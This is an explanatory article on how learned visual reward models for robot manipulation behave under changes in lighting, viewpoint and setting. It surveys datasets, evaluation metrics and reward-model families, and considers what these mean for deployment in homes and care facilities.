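# How visual reward models for robots behave under changed conditions in homes and care facilities

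## Visual reward models and distribution shift

A visual reward model is a learned model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a description of the task. Engineers use these scores to train robots and sort recordings, and some also use them to decide when a robot should stop. The models are attractive for homes and care facilities because there are few other ways to measure success there. An ordinary tray, for example, has no sensor to detect whether a robot has placed a cup on it.

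Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a tray. In the laboratory where engineers recorded the training videos, the arm sets the cup down in the middle of the tray and the reward model returns 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a kitchen, the arm sets the same cup down on the same spot of the same tray, but with a bright window behind the tray and the camera 20 centimetres lower, the model returns 0.40. The opposite error can also happen. The cup stands on the worktop behind the tray, but it appears to be on the tray when seen from the low camera, and the model returns 0.90. A high score for behaviour that has not achieved the task is called false credit.

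The numbers in the example are invented, but the effect is real. A reward model's predictions can change when the viewpoint changes or something blocks the view, even though the task state is the same. The task state is the set of physical facts that determine whether and how far the task is done, whatever the camera shows. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed around this effect. In one of its laboratory tasks, which is close to the example, an arm puts a cup on the plate of the same colour.

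### From images to a score

Two terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A policy is the program that turns a robot's observations into actions. A reward is a number that rates what the policy did. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the aim of training as finding the policy π with the highest value of

V^π = E^π[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t r_t ],

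where r_t is the reward at step t, E^π is the average over what happens under that policy, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now is worth 0.9³, about 0.73. The formula contains r and nothing about what the engineer had in mind, so a policy that trains on a faulty reward learns the fault as well.

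In a simulator, a few lines of code can compute the reward r from the exact positions of the cup and tray. In a real kitchen, those positions aren't available, so a visual reward model has to estimate the reward from images. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write a reward model as ŷ = F_θ(g, e), where g is the goal, e is the evidence about what the robot did, θ is the learned parameters and ŷ is the output.

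Some visual reward models use a single image as evidence. This is fast, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that similar images can mean different things depending on what happened before. A robot stirring a pot looks much the same at the start and at the end. Other models therefore use the video up to the present moment or the whole recording. The whole recording gives stronger evidence but comes too late to guide the robot while it works. Some models compare two images, such as those from before and after an action. Others combine several cameras, which helps when the robot's arm blocks one of them.

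The goal is usually a sentence, such as "put the cup on the tray", but it can also be a picture of the finished task or a video of someone doing it. A picture specifies physical details that a sentence does not, but Zhang and colleagues warn that visual goals are sensitive to viewpoint, object appearance and the layout of the scene. If a goal image shows a laboratory, comparing it with a kitchen measures differences in the table and lamps as well as in the position of the cup.

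Visual reward models return different kinds of output, which the survey by Liang and colleagues sorts into five families. Outcome models estimate whether the task has succeeded or is about to fail. Absolute Progress models estimate how far along the task is, often as a number from 0 to 1. Relative models return a preference between two executions, or the direction of change between two moments. Temporal Value models estimate the stage the robot has reached, the time it still needs, or its expected return, which is the discounted sum in the formula above, counted from the present moment. Hybrid models return several of these outputs. One hybrid model is Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which is built on a vision-language model (VLM), a model pretrained on text and images or video that can answer questions about them. Robometer returns a progress score and a success score for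 each frame and, given two videos, a preference between them.

These outputs can disagree without any of them being wrong. If the robot knocks the cup off the tray, a progress score should fall at once, but expected return may hardly fall if the policy is good at picking cups up again. Even a plain grade needs a rule. Lee and colleagues grade the final state of each attempt from 1 to 5, giving a 4 only when the place and intent are right but one minor requirement is missed. One person might give a 4 to a cup lying on its side on the tray, while another might give it a 3.

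### What the scores are for

Training a policy is the most demanding use of a reward model. Lee and colleagues used their model, RoboReward 8B, to train a laboratory arm on two tasks in settings that were new to the model. Success rose from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer, over 20 trials each. When a person gave the rewards instead, success reached 75% and 90%. In a similar experiment, Liang and colleagues used Robometer to raise an existing policy's success rate from 20% to 85% on a single-stage task within 45 minutes. With scores from RoboReward, the policy reached 55%. They attribute the lower result to RoboReward often giving the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the policy the wrong behaviour.

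A reward model can also label or select existing recordings. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four reward models to label 150 demonstrations of three tabletop tasks. They then trained policies on each set of labels with the same algorithm, so only the rewards differed. The policies succeeded in 16.7% of trials with the worst labels and 83.3% with the best, which came from their own model, DiTaR. With ten trials per task, the margins of error are wide, but not wide enough to explain this gap.

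The third use is supervision at run time. Liang and colleagues used Robometer's success score to end attempts automatically, so a person had to step in only to reset the scene. The survey also lists Reward-DAgger, a system that uses Robometer's output to decide when to ask a human for help.

Each use depends on a different property of the score. Selecting the best of ten recordings requires only that better recordings score higher. A stopping rule compares the score with a fixed threshold, so the score's actual value matters. Training demands more of the score than either, because the policy keeps trying new behaviour and drifts towards behaviour that the model scores too highly.

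### Three kinds of change

A model that works in the laboratory can fail elsewhere because the data have changed. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "distributional shift" to mean that the test distribution, P_test, differs from the training distribution, P_train. An input unlike the training data is out-of-distribution, though the paper notes that the field has no agreed precise definition of this term.

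For reward models it helps to split the shift by its cause. Let s be the task state, o the image, g the goal and y the correct score. Someone chooses a goal, the robot brings about a state, the camera turns the state into an image, and the goal settles what score the state deserves. As long as the image depends on the goal only through the state, the joint distribution is

p(g, s, o, y) = p(g) · p(s | g) · p(o | s) · p(y | s, g).

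An appearance shift is a change in p(o | s), meaning that the same state now produces different images. The bright window and the lower camera are both examples. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025) write the image as o(s; E), where E stands for the camera position, the lighting and the clutter. An appearance shift changes E but not s. Their paper is about policies, but the notation fits reward models equally well.

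When p(s | g) changes, different states occur. In a home, the cup may end up on a folded napkin or wedged against a plate on the tray. The correct score for each state does not change, but the training videos may contain no such state. When p(y | s, g) changes, the task itself means something different. A laboratory may accept a cup anywhere on the tray, while a care facility may want it away from the edge with the handle towards the resident. A model can then identify everything in the scene correctly and still return the wrong score, so making it more visually robust will not help.

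*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) counts a change as behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. Changes to lighting, viewpoint and the look of distractors (objects that the instruction does not concern) are therefore purely visual, while clutter that forces the robot to move differently is both visual and behavioural. That criterion is right for a policy, but for a reward model the changes should be divided by whether they alter the correct score. For example, a bowl in the arm's path forces a detour but does not alter what counts as a cup on a tray.

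Covariate shift is an older machine-learning term for a change in the inputs p(x) that leaves p(y | x) unchanged. An appearance shift fits this definition only while the image reveals the state. Suppose a high camera produces a certain picture only when the cup is on the tray. The correct success probability for that picture is 1. From a low camera, the same picture also arises when the cup is behind the tray. If half of such pictures now come from cups behind the tray, the correct probability is 0.5, even though cups end up on trays as often as before. Tu and colleagues give the same case with cubes, where one cube on top of another can look like one cube behind another. A second camera may supply the information missing from the image. If it doesn't, the model should abstain by reporting that the evidence is too weak to judge, rather than give a low score.

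### A two-part test

R(o, g) is the model's score. Stability means that if s and g stay fixed and the image shows the state well enough, R barely changes however the lighting or camera changes. For a model of expected return, the policy must also stay fixed, because expected return depends on which policy continues the task. Sensitivity means that R changes in the right direction when s changes in a way that matters for g.

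A reward model can be stable without being useful. Tu and colleagues measure stability as cross-view spread, the standard deviation of the scores that one state receives from different cameras. If three cameras film a cup on a tray and the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the spread is about 0.22. A model that returns 0.5 for every image has a spread of 0, the best possible value, but it gives the same score whether or not the cup is on the tray.

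The same problem appears in training, so Yang and colleagues use a loss with two terms. The first term pulls together the internal representations of images that show the same state under the same goal. An encoder could drive this term to zero by mapping every image to a single point, so the second term adds a penalty whenever the representations of two different states, or two different goals, are closer together than a set margin.

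Li and colleagues measured both stability and sensitivity on videos of successful executions. To test stability, they shifted the camera and recorded the percentage change in reward, which should ideally be 0. To test sensitivity, they cut each video into chunks and shuffled them, which should lower the reward. They compared DiTaR with VIPER and Diffusion Reward, which derive rewards from video-prediction models, and with ReWiND, which estimates progress.

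| Reward model | Simulation: camera shifted | Simulation: chunks shuffled | Real videos: camera shifted | Real videos: chunks shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | 24.3 | −28.9 | 4.2 | −7.0 |
| VIPER | 44.6 | −9.3 | 10.2 | −11.8 |
| Diffusion Reward | 42.8 | +0.5 | 32.3 | −1.6 |
| ReWiND | 59.5 | −15.9 | 60.8 | +19.1 |

DiTaR is the most stable of the four models, yet in simulation a harmless camera shift changed its reward almost as much as shuffling the order of events in the task did. Diffusion Reward hardly reacted to the shuffling, and ReWiND rewarded it on real videos. The word "barely" in the definition of stability therefore needs a reference point, and the natural one is how much the same score changes when the task really goes wrong. Shuffling is only a stand-in for real failure, because every cup in these videos still ends up where the expert put it.

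### How to read the metrics

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. If three attempts deserve the grades 5, 3 and 1 and the model gives 4, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2 and the MAE is 1. An error of 0.5 is modest for grades from 1 to 5 but very large for progress scored from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues found in simulation that reward models with lower MAE led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. However, MAE is only as good as the labels used to calculate it. On the cup-and-plate task, Tu and colleagues report an MAE of 0.154 for the original Robometer and 0.089 for their adapted version. The labels there rise steadily with time instead of following the cup, so the MAE measures how closely the scores match that steady rise rather than actual progress on the task.

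Kendall's tau is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. The variant τ_a is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a failed, a mediocre and a successful attempt receive 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. Two pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so τ_a = (2 − 1)/3, about 0.33. Ties add nothing to the numerator, so a model that gives every attempt the same score gets 0. Liang and colleagues apply τ_a to the final scores of whole attempts. Tu and colleagues apply it to the moments within one video, and also play videos backwards so that a model cannot do well by raising its score with every frame. On reversed clips, the original Robometer reached only 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 after ordinary fine-tuning on the tasks.

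Value-order correlation (VOC) is the correlation between a model's progress scores for a video and elapsed time. Researchers compute it on successful demonstrations, where later frames usually do show more progress. It is of little use on other videos. For example, if a cup is on the table in the first frame, in the gripper in the second, on the tray in the third and on the floor in the fourth, the correct progress scores are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0. These scores have a VOC of about 0.13, while a model that ignores the video and counts frames gets 1. The survey included such a frame counter as a control, and it scored higher on VOC than every real model.

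Macro-F1 is useful when one class is rare. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it identifies. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes. If progress rises in nine steps of a task and falls in one, a model that always predicts a rise is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.47. A model that identifies the fall but mistakes one rise for a fall is also right 90% of the time, but its Macro-F1 is 0.80.

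AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. If the robot then moves to a dim kitchen where every score halves, the order stays the same and so does the AUROC. But no score now reaches 0.5, so a robot programmed to stop at 0.5 will keep adjusting a cup that is already on the tray. Kendall's tau and VOC would not reveal this failure either, because they also depend only on order, while MAE and a direct comparison of scores for the same state would.

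## What the training footage shows and what homes and care facilities contain

A reward model's training videos determine whether a bright window or a low camera is unfamiliar to it. Developers often reuse a few large public collections of videos of robots handling objects. Lee and colleagues drew on one of them, Open X-Embodiment, for the RoboReward dataset, while Robometer has its own collection, RBM-1M.

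### Rooms, cameras and failures in the datasets

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is the collection with the most detailed record of its locations. It contains 350 hours of video from 564 scenes in 52 buildings in North America, Asia and Europe. A scene is a distinct workspace, so the sink and the refrigerator in one kitchen count as two, but new objects on the same worktop don't make a new scene. There are about 11 scenes per building, so the 564 scenes come from far fewer than 564 homes. Fifty people steered identical robot arms with hand controllers. Each robot had one camera on its wrist and two on adjustable tripods, which the collectors moved often enough to produce 1,417 viewpoints. The recording software prompted them now and then to change the room lighting or to add and remove objects.

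*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) has more recordings but fewer scenes. It pools 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. Khazatsky and colleagues count 311 scenes in it. A dataset with more recordings does not necessarily cover more scenes. MT-Opt, another dataset in their comparison, has 800,000 recordings of a single scene.

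The third collection, *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023), comes from one institution. It contains 60,096 attempts recorded in 24 environments, and most of the data come from seven toy kitchens. The first version, *Bridge Data* (2021), used children's play kitchens because they are cheap, sturdy and suited to small robots. The later set-up has four cameras, and the collectors moved two of them every 50 recordings. Because they added cameras during the project, most recordings have only the fixed view over the robot's shoulder.

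| | Open X-Embodiment | DROID | BridgeData V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | over 1 million | 76,000 successful, about 16,000 unsuccessful | 60,096 |
| Places | 34 laboratories; no total for buildings | 52 buildings | one institution |
| Scenes | 311 | 564 | 24 |
| Cameras | differ between the 60 datasets | two movable, one on the wrist | mostly one fixed view |
| Share from real homes | no figure | chart only, no percentage | no figure |
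| Recordings with people in view | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Failed attempts | no total | about 17% | no count |

Scene counts from different papers aren't always comparable. For the RH20T dataset, Khazatsky and colleagues count 7 scenes, while Walke and colleagues count 50 environments.

Khazatsky and colleagues used a vision-language model to sort DROID's scenes into types such as home kitchen, bedroom and industrial office. The types, which they published in a chart, do not include care facilities. The recording protocol also treats an operator in the camera's view as a mistake to prevent. That is sensible for teaching an arm to move, but it gives a reward model few examples from which to learn to ignore a person beside the tray.

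Failed attempts are useful to a reward model because they show what should receive a low score. Policy developers can discard them, as Khazatsky and colleagues did in their own experiments with DROID. The failures in DROID come from people steering the arm, who may fumble a cup but are unlikely to pick up the wrong one, which a policy might do. BridgeData V2 includes 9,731 recordings of a scripted program that fails frequently, according to Walke and colleagues, who don't give its failure rate.

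### Narrow datasets and shortcuts

A large collection of robot recordings can still lack variety. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, used pretrained vision models to convert the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, then measured how far apart the lists were. Compared with ordinary image datasets, the parts of Open X-Embodiment were much less varied, and DROID was less varied by several orders of magnitude.

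That last figure shows that robot scenes look alike, but it doesn't mean that DROID has a thousandth of the rooms. The diversity measure is 1 divided by the average of e^(−t·d²) over pairs of images, where d is the distance between two images and t is 20. If every squared distance fell from 1.0 to 0.65, the measure would fall by a factor of e⁷, about 1,100.

Xing and colleagues also found that the parts of Open X-Embodiment hardly overlap. This allows a model to learn a shortcut, which means relying on something irrelevant that happens to go with the right answer. Let u be what matters for the task, such as the instruction, and v something that doesn't, such as the camera position. For two equally weighted datasets with no values of u or v in common, and with u and v independent inside each, the normalised mutual information is

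Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4).

Ī runs from 0, when v gives no information about u, to 1, when v determines u. C measures the variety within the two datasets, in bits, as the sum of the entropies of u and v in each. If each dataset has one task and one camera position, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the camera position alone identifies the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions, C is 8 and Ī falls to 0.33.

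The effect also appeared on a real robot. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the policy π₀ on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the robot the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out the first. A reward model could learn a similar shortcut. If most failures in its training data came from one laboratory's cameras, it could give low scores to footage from those cameras whether or not the robot failed. This is an inference, since the experiment tested only policies.

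Other policy experiments suggest that varied training data helps. Khazatsky and colleagues trained policies on two samples of 7,362 DROID recordings, one from only 20 scenes and the other from across the whole dataset. The policies trained on the more varied sample did better under unfamiliar conditions. Walke and colleagues had another institution repeat three of their tasks with different cameras, lighting and objects. Four of the six methods did worse there and two did slightly better. The success rate of the best method, RT-1, fell from 47% to 40%, while that of a policy that works from goal images fell from 30% to 13%. These differences are rough estimates because each site ran only 30 trials per method, and both sites were laboratories rather than homes or care facilities.

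### What varies in lived-in rooms

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) class private homes and residential aged care homes as "extreme" environments for robots in their review, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*. In private homes, the light shifts during the day, and pets, visitors and mobility aids come and go. Floor plans, furniture and clutter differ between households. If something goes wrong with the robot, usually nobody on site has technical training.

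Care facilities are more uniform than homes in some ways, because room types repeat within a building and trained staff can put a displaced device back. But staff rotate, and they move chairs, tables and assistive equipment. Corridors and rooms contain walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands, which can block a camera's view as well as a robot's path.

Some of these conditions affect the sensor before any model processes the image. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that ordinary colour cameras are sensitive to changes in lighting, and that depth cameras have trouble with ambient light and reflective surfaces. A steel tray or a polished floor can therefore cause errors in a depth image even when the task has not changed. Over time, crockery gets scratched and table tops wear, and a cleaner may knock a fixed camera out of position.

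The review describes these conditions only qualitatively. It establishes that furniture moves and light changes, but not by how much or how many times a week, so readers can't use it to estimate how often a reward model would encounter each condition. Field studies don't always fill this gap. In *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise*, Zhao, Lopez and colleagues (2026) describe taking a robot into assisted living and memory care in 2025. They held the sessions in a quiet, well-lit room and kept the lighting and background noise consistent. That was reasonable for comparing sessions, but it removed much of the variation a robot would encounter in a resident's own room.

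More footage from real homes would help, but privacy limits how much developers can collect. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues argue that collecting labelled data on a large scale in private homes conflicts with residents' autonomy and with data protection. They recommend processing images on the device and keeping summaries instead of raw video. A developer who follows this advice has fewer images to help explain why a score was wrong.

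### Differences between homes and changes within one

A reward model can meet a new home, or it can meet a familiar home that has changed. Suppose a tester puts a cup correctly on a tray in home h in week t and records the score R. It can be written as

R(h, t) = μ + a(h) + b(h, t),

where μ is the average over homes, a(h) is the lasting offset of that home and b(h, t) is the change from one visit to the next.

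A tester who visits each home only once can't separate differences between homes from changes within a home over time. Suppose a correctly placed cup in the first home scores 0.60 on every visit because the camera always faces a window. In the second home it scores 0.90 in June and 0.60 in December, when the lamps are on by dinner time. A single round of visits in December gives 0.60 for both homes, but they need different remedies. In the first home, an engineer can lower the robot's stopping threshold once, at installation, if failures there score even lower. In the second home, a threshold of 0.75 chosen in June would reject every correctly placed cup in December.

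To test for differences between homes, researchers have to keep whole homes out of the training data. If they split the recordings at random, the same kitchen ends up in both the training and test sets, and the test overstates how well the model works in new homes. DROID's records include the name of the building, so researchers can already train on 42 buildings and test on the other ten. The precision of the result depends on the number of homes, even if each home has hundreds of recordings. Similarly, results from forty similar bedrooms in one care facility are weak evidence of how the model would perform in another.

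Testing for changes within a home requires repeat visits. The tester has to record the same task states, including failures such as a cup behind the tray, at several hours of the day and over several weeks. Existing footage is poorly suited to this. DROID's 350 hours average about 37 minutes per scene, and collectors typically moved on after about 20 minutes of recording. The lamp-switching prompts add some variety in lighting, but they can't reproduce a whole day of changing daylight or two months of rearranged furniture.

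### Robots in homes and care facilities in late 2026

NEO, a humanoid 168 centimetres tall, is the clearest example of a general-purpose home robot. In April, its maker, 1X (2026), announced that its California factory had begun full-scale production. The robots were going to the company's research laboratory and internal home testing, and it planned the first customer shipments for 2026. The announcement doesn't show that NEO works in customers' homes yet. Vargas (2026) reported in July, in *Home robots can already walk*, that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

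When the first owners receive 1X's NEO robot, it will be able to do only basic chores on its own, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an undated report on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. For other chores, an owner can book a session in which a 1X employee steers NEO remotely with a virtual-reality headset. In one early press trial, a person controlled every movement, and the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator.

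1X also uses these sessions to train its AI, although owners can decline to share data. The recordings could fill some of the gaps in the public datasets because they show real homes, filmed from the robot's head at about adult eye level instead of from a tripod. But 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view, and owners can close off rooms such as the bedroom. If the training recordings are blurred too, they will be of limited use for teaching a reward model about people.

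1X says it trains NEO with reinforcement learning in simulation, which can be done without a visual reward model. Its announcement mentions no learned visual reward, either in training or in the home.

Most robots now in care facilities handle few objects or none, according to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues. The deployments they describe mainly involve social robots, which talk, play or connect calls. The table below covers only the robots in these reports, not the whole market.

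| Robot | Setting and use | Learned visual reward |
|---|---|---|
| NEO | internal home testing in April 2026; household chores | not disclosed, on site or in training |
| Pepper, UK study | care home; social activities | not disclosed |
| Pepper, study by Zhao and colleagues | assisted living and memory care; conversation about personal photographs | none described for the robot's task |
| PARO, a robotic seal | dementia care; therapy and companionship | not disclosed |
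| ElliQ, a tabletop device | private homes; conversation and reminders | not disclosed |
| temi, a screen on wheels | long-term care; activities and remote check-ins | not disclosed |
| Blossom, a small soft robot | students' homes; therapy exercises | none in the described architecture |

The entry for Blossom comes from Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*. They lent the robot to four people aged 23 to 27 for six weeks. A web application ran the exercises and controlled when the robot spoke and moved, so the trial included no object handling for a reward model to score. The trial shows that a simple robot can operate in homes for weeks, but it provides little evidence about aged care or about judging tasks such as placing a cup on a tray.

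Studies of social robots can still reveal problems with visual scoring. Zhao and colleagues had a vision-language model examine one video frame per second and rate whether the resident was looking at the robot or its tablet, and whether the resident's expression was positive. They used these engagement ratings to analyse the sessions, not to reward the robot. One resident scored a perfect 1.00 for attention, but her session lasted five minutes and none of her replies were on topic. Her gaze alone was not enough to tell whether she was taking part in the conversation.

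## How a changed image changes the score and the robot's behaviour

A lamp or a lower camera changes the image, and how much the score changes depends on how the reward model calculates it. The four main methods are measuring the distance to a goal, estimating how likely a video is, predicting progress from the usual order of frames, and having a vision-language model (VLM) answer a question. Most models based on goal distance or video likelihood date from 2022 and 2023. Newer general-purpose reward models, such as Robometer and RoboReward, are VLMs trained further on robot videos.

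### Distance to a goal

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or a sentence. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained a network, VIP, on videos of people doing everyday tasks, with no robots in them. The training arranges the embeddings so that the distance from a frame to the last frame of its video reflects how many steps remain. To score a robot, an engineer supplies a picture g of the finished task. If φ(o) is the embedding of image o, the reward for one step is

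R = S(o_{t+1}) − S(o_t), where S(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖.

The robot earns a reward when the new image is closer to the goal picture than the previous one was. But φ summarises the whole image, so a different table or lamp also moves the embedding. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, one that tracks the cup and one that tracks the light, and the goal picture, taken by day, sits at (0, 0). By day the task starts at (3, 0) and ends at (0, 0), so the distance falls from 3 to 0 and the robot earns 3. In the evening a lamp adds 4 to the second number in every image. The task now starts at (3, 4), a distance of 5, and ends at (0, 4), a distance of 4, so the same movement earns only 1. Although the lamp is on throughout, subtracting the distances does not cancel its effect, because it adds 2 to the distance at the start and 4 at the end.

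Stating the goal in words avoids part of this problem, because a sentence has no lighting. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended VIP to language, using about 90,000 clips of people working in household kitchens. It measures the similarity between an image and a goal by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The kitchen's lighting and clutter can still affect this measure through the camera image.

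Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of similarity with no robot training at all. They took CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and computed

R = φ(o) · ψ(l) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖ψ(l)‖),

where ψ(l) is the embedding of the task description l. One of their tests, MountainCar, is a simple simulated problem in which a car has to climb a hill. With the plain default graphics, they could not train a policy that solved it. After they gave the car and the mountain realistic textures, the trained policies succeeded every time under most settings. The physics and the task were identical, so appearance alone decided whether the robot learned. The step from a schematic drawing to a textured scene is much larger than switching on a lamp, however, and the result says little about how sensitive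 CLIP would be in a kitchen.

The successful runs also used a correction for irrelevant image content. Rocamonde and colleagues wrote a second, neutral description, such as "a humanoid robot" beside "a humanoid robot kneeling", and drew a line L through the two text embeddings. The corrected reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²,

where s is the image embedding, g is now the embedding of the task description, both scaled to length 1, and proj_L(s) is the point on the line nearest to s. At α = 1 everything at right angles to the line disappears. If the lamp's effect lies entirely in that direction, it disappears too. So might something that matters, such as whether the cup is upright, which is why they treated α as a setting to tune. Most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either extreme.

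Another correction subtracts the first image of the attempt. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formula for a CLIP-based method known as ZeST:

r_i = (F(s_i) − F(s_0)) · (L(x) − L(x_0)).

F embeds images and L embeds text, s_0 is the first image, x is the instruction, and x_0 is its opposite (for example, "open microwave" if the instruction is "close microwave"). If a lamp adds the same vector to every image embedding, subtracting the first image's embedding removes it exactly. If the lamp comes on halfway through the task, the vector remains in the calculation of every later reward.

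By 2025 researchers were using these scores mainly as baselines. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared several reward models on demonstrations of 17 unfamiliar tasks in a simulator. The correlation between LIV's score and elapsed time was −0.03, rising to 0.55 after LIV was fine-tuned on related tasks. ReWiND's own progress model reached 0.83.

### Likelihood under a video model

VIPER, from Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, needs neither a goal picture nor a sentence. Its developers train a model on expert videos to predict the next frame, and then pay the robot for being predictable:

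r_t = ln p_θ(x_{t+1} | x_{1:t}).

The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the frame that actually follows. In practice the model conditions only on the last few frames, and a further term rewards exploration. A separate network first turns each frame into a grid of codes, 16 by 16 for the tabletop tasks, and the log-probabilities of all 256 codes are summed, so a code for the window counts as much as a code for the cup. Suppose an unfamiliar bright window covers 40 codes and lowers the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.3. This lowers the reward by 40 × ln 3, or about 44. If moving the cup correctly raises the probability of six codes from 0.1 to 0.9, that adds only 6 × ln 9, or about 13. The window may lower the reward less once the model is conditioning on bright frames, but only if it can predict from frames like these.

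One observed case comes from the video game Pong. The expert in the training videos never conceded a point, so the videos only showed an opponent's score of zero. Once the opponent scored, the reward became noisier and the trained player more erratic. The scoreboard was visible in the image but doesn't affect where the ball goes next, and covering it during training made the player more stable.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, replaced the likelihood of the actual frame with a measure of the model's uncertainty. Their video model generates several versions of the next frame from the recent history z_c, and the reward is higher when these versions agree:

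r = −H(p_θ(· | z_c)),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the predictions are. The idea is that a model trained on experts makes more consistent predictions after expert-like behaviour. Huang and colleagues then subtract the average reward on the expert videos and divide by its standard deviation. If that average is −100 and the standard deviation is 10, a flawless movement that yields −130 in an unfamiliar kitchen receives −3. Because both constants come from the training videos, they carry the old room's scale into the new one.

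On expert videos that the models had not been trained on, VIPER's likelihood-based reward dropped noticeably even though the behaviour was optimal. Rewards that used entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, stayed close to those for familiar videos. The comparison covered seven simulated tasks and did not test lighting or camera position separately.

### Progress learned from the order of frames

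ReWiND belongs to a family of models that learn progress from time. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so frame 30 of 100 should score 0.3. If the video does not match the instruction, every frame should score 0. For an instruction z, a matching video o and a mismatched video o′, the loss is

Σ_t (R(o_{1:t}, z) − t/T)² + Σ_t R(o′_{1:t}, z)².

For a squared error, the best possible prediction is an average. On matching videos it is the average of t/T over all the training moments that look alike:

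R*(o_{1:t}, z) = E[t/T | o_{1:t}, z].

Any visible feature that correlates with elapsed time improves this prediction, whether or not it is part of the task. If the person steering the arm always leaned back near the end and let more light fall on the tray, brightness would predict completion. A lamp in someone's home could then raise the score even though the cup is still on the worktop.

Zhang and colleagues add failures by playing part of a demonstration backwards. An arm that has just gripped a cup then appears to let it go, and the labels fall. This prevents the model from simply raising its score with every frame. Without rewinding, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56. If the light changes during a demonstration, the model can still link brightness to progress, because rewinding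 reverses the change in light along with the movement of the cup.

ReWiND's image encoder is DINOv2, a general-purpose network that stays frozen while a small network on top learns to predict progress. Zhang and colleagues froze it because their demonstration sets were small and fine-tuning the encoder sometimes hurt performance on new tasks. The small network therefore has to handle any changes that an unfamiliar room causes in the embeddings. Their standard method includes about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the place where the robot will work. Without those demonstrations, the rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.18. This experiment was in a simulator, but it suggests that a household might have to supply 75 to 100 demonstrations before the scores were useful.

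In one real demonstration, two robot arms picked up a sponge, passed it between them and scrubbed a plate, but the score followed their progress poorly. Zhang and colleagues suggest three likely reasons: the large public dataset they used had no two-armed robots, the sponge was partly out of sight, and the camera was badly placed. A single example is not enough to tell how much each of these contributed.

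### Vision-language models that grade or compare

A general vision-language model can score a video without reward training. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes GVL, a method that gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 frames of a video and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each. When the frames were in order, the model returned steadily rising numbers for good and bad attempts alike. GVL therefore shuffles all the frames except the first, which serves as a reference point, so that the model has to judge progress from each picture. A lamp that comes on halfway through would weaken this safeguard, because the model could use brightness to tell earlier frames from later ones.

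GVL worked much less well with openly available models, which are poor at writing down consistent numbers. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, avoid written numbers altogether. They show the model the video up to time t, state that it completes the task, and read off the probability that the model's next word is "True":

r_t = ln p_θ(True | video up to t, instruction).

Using the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, this method achieved a value-order correlation of 0.94 on 497 successful real-robot recordings, compared with 0.32 for GVL on the same model. The score also depended on the instruction, averaging −1.68 with the correct one and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks.

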